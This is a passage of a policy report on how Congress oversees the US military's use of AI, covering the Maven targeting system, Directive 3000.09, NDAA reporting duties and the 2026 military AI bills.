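# Congressional oversight of AI in US combat operations: existing law, proposals, gaps and the limits of review after the fact

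## How the US military uses AI in strikes, and how Congress oversees the military

The United States military has used artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2017 to help its staff find targets, rank them and match them with weapons. This became a public issue in 2026, when US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January and began a large air campaign against Iran with Israel on February 28. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) runs these tools mostly under its own policies and contracts with software companies. Congress has the power to regulate the armed forces but has done very little about their use of AI, according to *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), a primer from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

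The AI that officials and reporters have described in the 2026 Iran strikes is mainly decision-support software, which analyzes data or recommends targets or plans to a person, who then decides. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets policy for such weapons. Much of the public argument about military AI concerns autonomous weapons, but the software used in the strikes mostly serves an earlier stage, when people are working out what to hit.

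### The targeting cycle and the Maven Smart System

The targeting cycle is the series of steps for finding, identifying, approving and striking a target, then assessing the result. The Air Force divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The main AI system in the cycle is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon effort to help analysts search drone video for objects that might appear only briefly. Google, the first contractor, let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees protested in 2018. According to *Rules of engagement* (Cullen, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the project's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, held that humans should still make the final targeting decisions and that the laws of war should apply to AI as they do to any other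 means of fighting.

Finding means noticing that something may be a target. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, text, social media posts and data that the Pentagon buys from commercial brokers on one map. Computer vision software, which recognizes patterns in images, marks people, vehicles and equipment for an analyst to look at. Accuracy has been a weak point. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites early tests in which Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow, Maven's rate was 30 percent. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Manson described a case in which Microsoft, then supplying algorithms to the project, gave up on finer categories and sorted objects only into "vehicles" and "people," a label that does not distinguish fighters from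 children. Manson added that the algorithms have since improved and that early cases do not represent their current performance.

Fixing a target means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. Manson compares the Maven screen to Google Earth, with white dots that give each object's coordinates, elevation and whether it is friend or foe. Tracking then keeps the object in view until a strike, which matters most for things that move. Newer language models can add context at this stage. Gregory Allen, who helped write the Pentagon's AI policy, said in Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) that a 2019 model could report that a drone image showed 20 people, while a current one can add that none of them were there yesterday and that they are standing beside a vehicle with a certain range. He said it can "almost write the first draft of the intelligence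 report" for an analyst to review.

In the step that the Air Force calls "target", staff choose a weapon, weigh the danger to civilians and seek approval. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a Pentagon official's demonstration of Maven, which compares the aircraft and artillery within reach and presents a commander with options. Palantir also sells a tool that searches a circle around the proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the search always includes the No Strike List, a worldwide register of protected civilian sites, but the user picks the radius, the other data sets and how many times to run the check. The tool can make a check faster and wider, but the list can be out of date, so the tool can still miss protected sites. The Pentagon is reportedly also using AI to evaluate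 whether a strike would be legal, according to the Brennan Center.

A person approves strikes, and how senior that person must be depends on the rules for the operation, which the military largely keeps secret. Retired general David Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that early in the Afghanistan war, the four-star general in charge of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which covers the Middle East and nearby countries, had to approve every bomb. Planners told Deptula that approval for a strike in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days. Policy caused those delays, so better software alone would not have removed them.

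Engaging means carrying out the strike, which is the job of an aircrew, a ship or an artillery unit. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) notes that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The faster delivery protects the crew but does not directly affect the choice of target.

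The last step is assessing whether the weapon hit, whether it worked, and whom else it harmed. Less is public about the use of AI at this step. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. Nearly nine months into the war, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the first-day strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

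AI appeals to the military because it saves labor. In the Scarlet Dragon exercise series, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The Army then set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. By the spring of 2026, Maven had more than 25,000 accounts across every US combatant command.

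### Documented uses, 2019 to 2026

Manson's book, published in March 2026, contains the earliest well-described case of an AI-aided strike. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, a village in Syria. While most surveillance was on the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm laborers home from an olive press. The strike killed two of them and maimed the third, Barakat. The military rejected Barakat's claim, then opened a second review after reporting by NPR and never released the result. On this account, Maven detected the vehicle, as it was built to do, and people judged it hostile. The number of other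 strikes Maven has aided since it arrived in Iraq and Syria in December 2017 remains classified.

Even acknowledged uses of AI can be hard to confirm. Weeks after US airstrikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior US official said AI had helped identify the targets. CENTCOM later said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), which names Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as a civilian killed in the strikes.

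The evidence for Venezuela is thinner. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, in the raid that captured Maduro. The report is not an official account, and it does not specify what Claude did. A language model might summarize intercepted messages, translate, or rehearse scenarios, none of which amounts to choosing a target.

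For Iran, by contrast, officials have spoken on the record about using AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, confirmed in March that "warfighters are leveraging a variety of advanced AI tools" and said that work that had taken hours or days now took seconds. Cooper did not name the tools in that statement, but Manson reported that Maven was among them. A Washington Institute analysis by a serving Air Force officer describes Claude as a reasoning layer inside Maven.

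The most specific official statement came from a lawsuit over air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power two of its data centers. The government asked the court to dismiss the case and attached a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes Stanley's statement that xAI's model Grok, working through Maven, "enabled" American forces to hit 2,000 separate targets with more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours. Stanley also wrote that Maven users process nearly two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day on the top-secret network, and listed targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment among the uses. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation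 Epic Fury in a Mississippi AI data* (2026) points out that Stanley did not explain how operators used Grok in combat.

There are two reasons to give the declaration less weight. The government was arguing that Grok is vital to national security, so it had a strong incentive to present Grok's part as large. The declaration's figure also resembles the military's own total. On the Wednesday after the war began, the US military announced that it had hit more than 2,000 targets in four days. Stanley seems to have attributed nearly all of the American targets in that period to Grok, although other accounts put Claude in the same role. "Enabled" may mean only that Grok was running somewhere in the system used for the strikes.

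### What the strike counts can and cannot tell

The US announced that it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, in a CENTCOM fact sheet, more than 13,000 in 38 days. Just Security cites reporting that the first-day figure was ten times what the military could process before Maven. Airwars has also given a figure of 17,000 targets in 40 days, which probably combines US and Israeli strikes. The Jerusalem Post (2026) puts Israel's total over 38 days at around 4,000, which brings the sum of the two countries' totals to about 17,000.

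These figures do not all measure the same thing. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) explains that one target can take several strikes and one strike several munitions, with no standard ratio between them. Israel's 4,000 targets had some 6,700 components and took about 10,800 attacks, because the Israeli military may count a whole base as one target. Pentagon officials said that the two countries had struck over 15,000 targets by day 14. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes more than half of those to Israel. That would be nearly twice Israel's own total for the whole campaign, so the two counts must have used different units.

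The pace was fast by any of these measures. The US and Israel said they had hit more targets in 100 hours than the coalition against the Islamic State reported hitting in its first six months. Airwars infers that AI was probably contributing to the American target lists, but says it is unclear exactly how. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a much stronger claim about his own company's product. He said one person had done the planning for twice as many targets in two weeks as 50 to 100 people once did in six months. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on how Maven had performed.

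There are other explanations for the speed. The campaign hit a thousand targets on day one and a little over 2,000 by day four, so the rate after the first day was roughly 350 a day, close to the average for the full 38 days. CSIS suggests that the rate fell partly because the original list ran out and new targets take time to identify and validate, and partly because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. With a list prepared before the war, the military could have carried out the opening burst with much less AI. The US has also used Maven in Yemen, yet its 2025 campaign there against the Houthi movement averaged under 20 targets a day, which suggests that the number of aircraft and the ambition of the campaign matter a great deal. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

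Officials have confirmed that the military was using AI and carried out many strikes, but the public evidence does not establish how much of the pace was due to AI. It supports little more than Manson's statement that the first day was "not exclusively down to AI".

### How Congress oversees the military

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to raise and fund the armed forces and to make rules for them. Congress oversees the military through laws, funding and demands for information, which vary considerably in force. It does not approve individual strikes or targets.

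An authorizing law is Congress's strongest tool for setting rules. It can create an office, attach conditions to a program or forbid a practice, and it binds the Pentagon until Congress changes it. For example, the Trump administration sought to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains the military to reduce civilian deaths, but first needed Congress to repeal the law requiring the center, a Pentagon official told Air & Space Forces Magazine. But a statute does not guarantee that the Pentagon will staff or support the work. By March 2026 the Pentagon had shut down most of its civilian protection efforts, the Brennan Center found, and had halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing.

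Appropriations are the yearly laws that provide money. Authorizing a program does not fund it, and Congress can also use an appropriations act to bar the Pentagon from spending money on a given purpose. Maven was due to become a "program of record" by the end of September 2026, which Manson explained would give it a consistent stream of funding from Congress. That makes it easier for Palantir and the military to plan ahead, and gives the committees that write the budget a regular chance to ask about the system or attach conditions.

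Congress can require reports, either in the text of a law or in the written report that a committee publishes with its bill. Agencies have a legal duty to provide the reports a law requires, and by custom they usually also provide those that only a committee report requires. Congress can also pass a law requiring that it be notified of an act or a change, but a notification requirement does not by itself give Congress the power to stop that act or change.

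Members of Congress can question officials at hearings, which are public or, for classified matters, closed. Hearings put members' questions on the record but do not guarantee good answers. On April 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AI gave an advantage in "targeting cycles, you name it". Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked Hegseth to reconfirm what the Pentagon planned to use the technology for. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, said that Hegseth had yet to promise that AI would not make final targeting decisions.

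Congressional committees can back a hearing with a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In practice the majority party on a committee controls its subpoenas, and enforcing one against the executive branch is slow. The Senate also votes on whether to confirm the defense secretary and the secretary's senior deputies, and on the promotion of generals and admirals. Senators use those votes to extract commitments to testify and provide information, but they lose most of that leverage once the Senate has confirmed someone.

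The Government Accountability Office (GAO) and inspectors general conduct slower reviews. The GAO belongs to Congress and examines programs when a committee asks or a law requires it. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. Inspectors general work inside the departments they examine and report to both the department's head and Congress. The defense secretary may halt an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general that touches on operational plans, intelligence or certain other sensitive matters if national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days.

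### How a defense authorization act becomes law

Congress makes most of its rules for the military through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defense policy law it has enacted every year since 1961. Few other bills are as likely to pass, so members try to add their military proposals to it. Several senators introduced military AI bills in May and June 2026 for that reason, ahead of the Senate committee's work on the NDAA.

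The process starts with the president's budget request. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees hold hearings on the request, then each drafts and amends its own bill in a session called a markup, which is public in the House committee and mostly private in the Senate committee. Each bill then goes to its full chamber, where members can offer more amendments. In the Senate, ending debate normally takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. The appropriations committees write the matching spending bill separately, through their defense subcommittees, and the intelligence committees write their own yearly bill for the spy agencies.

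Because the two chambers produce different texts, the leaders of the armed services committees have to negotiate a single one. They can do this in a formal conference committee, but in recent years they have more often negotiated informally and mostly out of public view. Both chambers vote on the result, and it goes to the president to sign or veto. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, as it did when President Trump vetoed the NDAA for fiscal 2021.

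The two versions for fiscal 2027 are S.4784 in the Senate and H.R.8800 in the House. A provision in only one bill becomes law only if the negotiators keep it, and they can rewrite it or turn a prohibition into a request for a report.

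## What the law already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress

Each of the last three NDAAs requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on autonomous weapons or military AI. Most of these requirements depend on Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon wrote and can change without a vote in Congress. The directive's definitions, which exclude most software like Maven, therefore determine much of what the committees learn.

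### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), divides weapons into three classes according to what the operator still has to do once the weapon is active:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
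- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.
- An autonomous weapon needs no further input from an operator. The directive counts supervised weapons as part of this class.

The difference between these classes can be small. A missile is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it against a particular formation of enemy tanks, because the operator has selected the target group. If the missile can instead attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous.

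The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this does not mean a person must select each target. A Pentagon official described a stricter rule in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive also does not ban any type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense and other outlets at the time. He called the revision "not a major policy change".

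Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the design. They check that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that the weapon will stop or ask the operator for input if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

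Before the weapon is fielded (made available for operational use), the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. By then the Pentagon must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, trained its operators, finished the legal review and set up monitoring for changes that could make it fail.

Early prototypes can go ahead without review or approval, because formal development of a major program begins only after the Pentagon has matured the technology. But a prototype counts as fielded once the military puts it into operational use. An approved weapon also needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings take it outside the original approval.

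All semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by engaging objects such as incoming missiles, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, or systems that are not weapons.

The last of these exclusions matters most for the software used in Iran. Maven helps people choose targets, so the Pentagon can treat it as something other than a weapon. Arguably, it is a semi-autonomous weapon, because the directive's definition includes weapon systems that identify and prioritize possible targets for an operator. But semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, so Maven would not need the review either way, as long as people select the targets.

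The Pentagon also has general guidance on responsible AI, which is weaker than the directive and rests largely on a 2021 memo with six tenets, including testing and real-time monitoring. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, among them tools that identify targets, and published the results on October 14, 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are "not a department instruction". Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the answers may improve, but the office that manages education on the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorized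 jobs by February.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. For years outsiders could not tell whether the review was being used. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. This could mean that no program had met the criteria, or that any that did had received waivers. In September 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

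The 2023 directive took effect when Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, approved it. The statutes that refer to the directive do not require the Pentagon to keep it, and a later official can loosen, tighten or cancel it the same way.

### The reports Congress has required since 2023

Congress responded by requiring information about the directive and how the Pentagon applies it. The fiscal 2026 NDAA, which became law on December 18, 2025, added broader duties concerning AI models and AI security.

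| Provision | What the Pentagon must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 NDAA, section 251 | A briefing on any change to Directive 3000.09 and the reasons for it | Within 30 days after the change |
| Fiscal 2025 NDAA, section 1066 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | By December 31, 2025, then yearly through 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 1061 | Written notice of any waiver under the directive | Within 30 days after the waiver |
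| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 1533 | A briefing on the assessment of major AI systems | After the assessment, which is due by 2028 |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 1512 | A report on AI security threats and protections | By August 31, 2026 |

Information about the directive goes to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber. The text of Section 251 quoted by DefenseScoop (2023) requires a briefing, although the section is often described as a duty to notify the committees. Officials can give a briefing orally, without leaving the committees a written record for checking later claims.

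The yearly report under section 1066 gives the committees more information. It must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved under the directive, those that received a waiver, those still under review and those that were rejected (DefenseScoop, 2024). The committees can use the list of rejected weapons to see whether the review ever stops one. But weapons exempt from the senior review can be left off these lists. Under the directive, Pentagon acquisition guidance should require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, but none of the reporting provisions requires them to send that explanation to Congress.

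Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers as they happen. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, in AGORA's database of AI laws, the Pentagon must explain the reason for each waiver, describe the weapon or technology and estimate how long the waiver will last. The section also adds legal reviews to the yearly report, so the committees should learn if the Pentagon has waived one. Unlike the yearly report, the waiver notice has no expiry date.

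The Pentagon has 30 days to report a waiver to Congress, which is a long time in an air campaign. If it had granted a waiver on February 28, 2026, when the strikes on Iran began, it could lawfully have waited until March 30 to report it. By then, about 30 of the campaign's first 38 days would have passed. There is no public evidence that it granted such a waiver.

Section 1533 comes closest to covering the AI models inside Maven. It creates a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to assess AI models across the department, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives the deadlines as June 2026 for setting up the team and June 2027 for its assessment framework. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April 2026 that Congress "has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability". That is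 consistent with Section 1533 if "legislated" means setting limits, because the section requires the Pentagon to examine its models and brief Congress but lets the Pentagon decide how good a model must be. The assessments may come nearly two years after the Iran strikes.

The same act requires a Pentagon policy on AI security and a steering committee on the future of AI, which the Institute for Law & AI lists among the act's notable provisions. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* calls for a security report on threats to AI systems and the measures that protect them. The report would help the committees judge whether an enemy could tamper with a targeting model, but not whether the model had helped select the wrong building as a target.

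Little public evidence shows whether the Pentagon has complied with these laws. Its first annual report on autonomous weapons was due on December 31, 2025, but neither the Pentagon nor the committees appear to have said publicly whether it was submitted. Nearly four months after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service described the requirement without mentioning a report. The Pentagon may well have submitted it privately, since the law requires it to inform the committees, not the public.

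A briefing required by law can still leave senators without the information they expected, as happened to members of both parties with a different briefing, on the National Defense Strategy. The NDAA required Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, to brief the Senate Armed Services Committee on the strategy by September 15, 2026. Colby's office is also responsible for Directive 3000.09. *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, quotes Republican Senator Kevin Cramer describing the session as "dodge and punt". Mike Rounds, another Republican, said the Pentagon owed the committee a report and had not provided it. Republican Jim Banks disagreed and said Colby had answered all his questions.

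### Notice, waiting periods and approval

Under all of these AI provisions, Congress learns of a decision only after the Pentagon has made it. In other national security laws, Congress has sometimes given itself an earlier or stronger role.

The most common duty is to notify Congress after the act. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending US forces into hostilities and explain the circumstances, the legal authority and the expected scope and duration. Another law, 10 U.S.C. 130f, requires the defense secretary to give the defense committees written notice within 48 hours of sensitive military operations, including lethal and capture operations outside a declared theater of active armed conflict. Neither law requires the military to disclose whether AI helped to find the target. Both deadlines are much shorter than the 30 days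 the Pentagon has to report a waiver or a change to its autonomous weapons policy.

The president must sign a finding that a covert action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and must normally report the finding to the intelligence committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight congressional leaders, or can delay the notice and later explain why. Members notified in advance can object privately while the plan can still change, but they cannot veto it.

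The executive branch must notify Congress of a large arms sale and then wait before completing it, usually 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and a few other allies. The wait gives members time to pass a law blocking the sale, although the president can skip the wait by declaring an emergency. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* mentions a current case, a possible $621.9 million sale of F-16 support equipment to Ukraine.

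Approval is the strongest requirement, because an action can't go ahead unless Congress or one chamber agrees. The Pentagon's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command shows how approval differs from notice. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law and has to notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm the four-star officer who leads it, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants for it may need new legislation. Congress therefore has little control over the command's creation, more over its leadership, and possibly the most over its budget and purchasing powers.

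If Congress does nothing, an action subject to a waiting period can go ahead, but one that requires approval cannot. For example, an arms sale proceeds if Congress does not act in time, whereas a nominee cannot be confirmed without a Senate vote.

### Why Congress cannot veto a decision by resolution

From the 1930s, Congress wrote "legislative vetoes" into many laws. These let one or both chambers cancel an executive act by passing a resolution that never went to the president. The Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

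The case began when an immigration judge spared Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya who had overstayed a visa, from deportation. Immigration law let either chamber of Congress overrule such decisions, and the House did so in 1975. The Supreme Court held that the House had exercised legislative power, because its vote changed a person's legal rights. The Constitution requires legislation to pass both chambers and then go to the president for signature or veto, but the resolution had passed only the House and had not gone to the president.

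Justice Byron White argued in dissent that Congress needed the legislative veto to control the large powers it had delegated. Without it, White wrote, Congress would have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and leaving major policy to the executive branch. Congress faces much the same choice with military AI, because the technology changes quickly, and has so far left the detailed rules to the Pentagon.

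Congress can still block an executive decision by passing a joint resolution, which has the force of law, but the president can veto it. Presidents usually defend their own administration's decisions, so opponents need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. In 2019 Congress passed three joint resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override them.

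Under *Chadha*, Congress also could not give the House Armed Services Committee the power to cancel a revision of Directive 3000.09. It could forbid the Pentagon to spend money on a type of autonomous weapon until Congress passes a law approving it, or write the directive's requirements into law, as some of the 2026 bills would partly do. Either step would require a new law, but the president would then need Congress's agreement to change the rule.

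Custom sometimes gives congressional committees a veto. The Pentagon normally seeks the defense committees' consent before it moves large sums between accounts, because it wants their goodwill when they consider its next budget. But in 2019 it moved $1 billion toward a border barrier without that consent.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued to the Senate that the autonomous weapons policy needs frequent updating. Michael is one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Rounds told NOTUS in June that a policy on this technology can be out of date six months after the military adopts it. Horowitz was less convinced that the existing text was a problem and told NOTUS that the 2023 version was meant to adapt to new technologies. But Horowitz wasn't very worried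 about a revision either, and trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

President Trump ordered the update on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue a revised directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum says the update should "ensure the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and fit a wider policy of removing unnecessary barriers to AI. It gives no instructions on the three classes of weapon, the senior review or the exemptions.

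The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of its January 2023 directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The revision may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without releasing it, although it cleared the 2023 version for public release. The 2023 version is still the latest public one, so nobody outside the government can say how the revision would change the rules.

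Section 251 did not entitle Congress to see a draft. It requires the Pentagon to brief the committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and missing the president's deadline does not start that period. If the Pentagon had issued the revision on September 3, it could have waited until October 3 to brief them. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its version of the NDAA months earlier, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported in July. Senators therefore wrote their own rules on autonomous weapons without knowing what the Pentagon's would be.

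Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what considerations were shaping the update, but had received no answer when NOTUS published its story about a week later. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has since briefed the defense committees.

The memorandum creates its own reporting duties within the executive branch. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, and allows exceptions of up to a year. The agency head must report each exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the published text does not require anyone to tell Congress. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex and a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, both due within the same 90 days, but Section 251 covers neither.

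The revision could change what Congress learns even if Congress doesn't change the law, because sections 1061 and 1066 rely on the directive's review process. If the Pentagon exempted more weapons from the senior review, it would need fewer waivers and have fewer to report. The Pentagon could also widen the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring some targeting software under the senior review and into the yearly report. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

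Section 251 refers only to Directive 3000.09, while the two later laws also cover any successor. If the Pentagon moved its policy into a document with a different number, it could argue that section 251 no longer required it to brief Congress on changes. That argument would be weak for the move itself, since cancelling the directive is arguably a change to it, but stronger for later edits to the new document.

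The Pentagon has already changed another important policy on AI in targeting without a public announcement. In April 2026 it approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what US forces strike. Bloomberg obtained the document, which is unclassified but not public, and described it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a possible move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Section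 251 does not require the Pentagon to brief Congress when the targeting doctrine changes, even though the doctrine is closer to the work Maven does than Directive 3000.09 is.

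## What the 2026 bills would require, and where they stand

Members of Congress introduced seven bills on military AI between March and July 2026. Six would limit or set conditions on the Pentagon's use of AI, and the seventh would order a study of how AI affects troops. None appears to have passed on its own, but the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of their content into its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA (the Senate bill). The House version (the House bill) has fewer and looser rules. In early December the two armed services committees were still negotiating a single text, and it was not publicly known whether the AI sections had survived.

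| Bill | Sponsors | Introduced in 2026 | Main device | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin (D) | March 17 | Three bans, one with a waiver | Bans are in the Senate bill, without the waiver |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand (D) | June 2 | Senior approval and notice to Congress before use | Introduced; the Senate bill omits its ban on AI in nuclear targeting |
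| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act | Schiff (D) | June 8 | An accountable commander, and reviews before development and fielding | In committee |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense (RAIDA) Act | Coons (D), Reed (D) | June 8 | Testing, certification and risk categories | Main source of the Senate bill's section 1647 |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly (D) | By June | Design and training that keep commanders in control | Substantial parts are in the Senate bill |
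| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness (WARP) Act | Kelly (D), Cotton (R) | By June | Study of AI's effects on troops | In the Senate bill |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Beyer (D), Barrett (R), Jacobs (D) | July 17 | Human oversight and a non-AI check of targets | Introduced in the House |

### Three bans and a waiver

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wrote the shortest and earliest of the bills. Her *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would bar the Pentagon from three uses of AI. Two of the bans resemble limits that Anthropic had refused to drop from its Pentagon contract a few weeks earlier.

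The first ban covers "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon", so software could still warn of an incoming attack, propose targets or advise the president on how to respond. Slotkin's stated aim is wider. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a one-page summary from her office, argues that the decision to launch should remain solely with the commander in chief. But a president who followed a machine's advice to launch would arguably comply with the ban, as long as people carried out the order.

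Under the second ban, the Pentagon could not use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people or groups in the United States without a legal basis specific to the case. The ban would cover data from any source, including data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon could still use AI to monitor a named suspect under a court order, but it could never use AI solely to watch activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and assembly.

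The third ban, the most relevant to combat, forbids lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which is nearly the standard already in Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon believes its weapons meet that standard, so the ban would probably not rule out any weapon in its current arsenal, but it would keep a later official from dropping the standard. The ban would not affect a strike in which Maven proposed the target and a person approved it, because no autonomous weapon would be involved.

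The third ban would also require all other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the directive "dated January 25, 2023". This requirement may matter more than the ban itself. If the Pentagon loosened the directive under President Trump's June order, it would still have to follow the 2023 text until Congress changed the law.

The defense secretary could waive the third ban for a particular weapon for up to a year at a time, and the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. The secretary would have to make the decision personally and certify in writing to the defense committees that extraordinary circumstances affecting national security require the waiver and that the weapon makes no more errors than trained people doing the same job. In effect, the secretary could let a weapon kill with less human judgment than the Pentagon considers appropriate if tests showed that it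 was at least as accurate as a person.

These terms are stricter than those of the directive's existing waiver. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress within five days instead of 30, so for a waiver granted on February 28, when the Iran campaign began, the deadline would have been March 5 instead of March 30. The notice would have to include test results, the intended time and place of use, and a plan for monitoring the weapon. A secretary could not honestly certify an untested weapon in the middle of a war, so the waiver would mainly help programs that had already done the testing.

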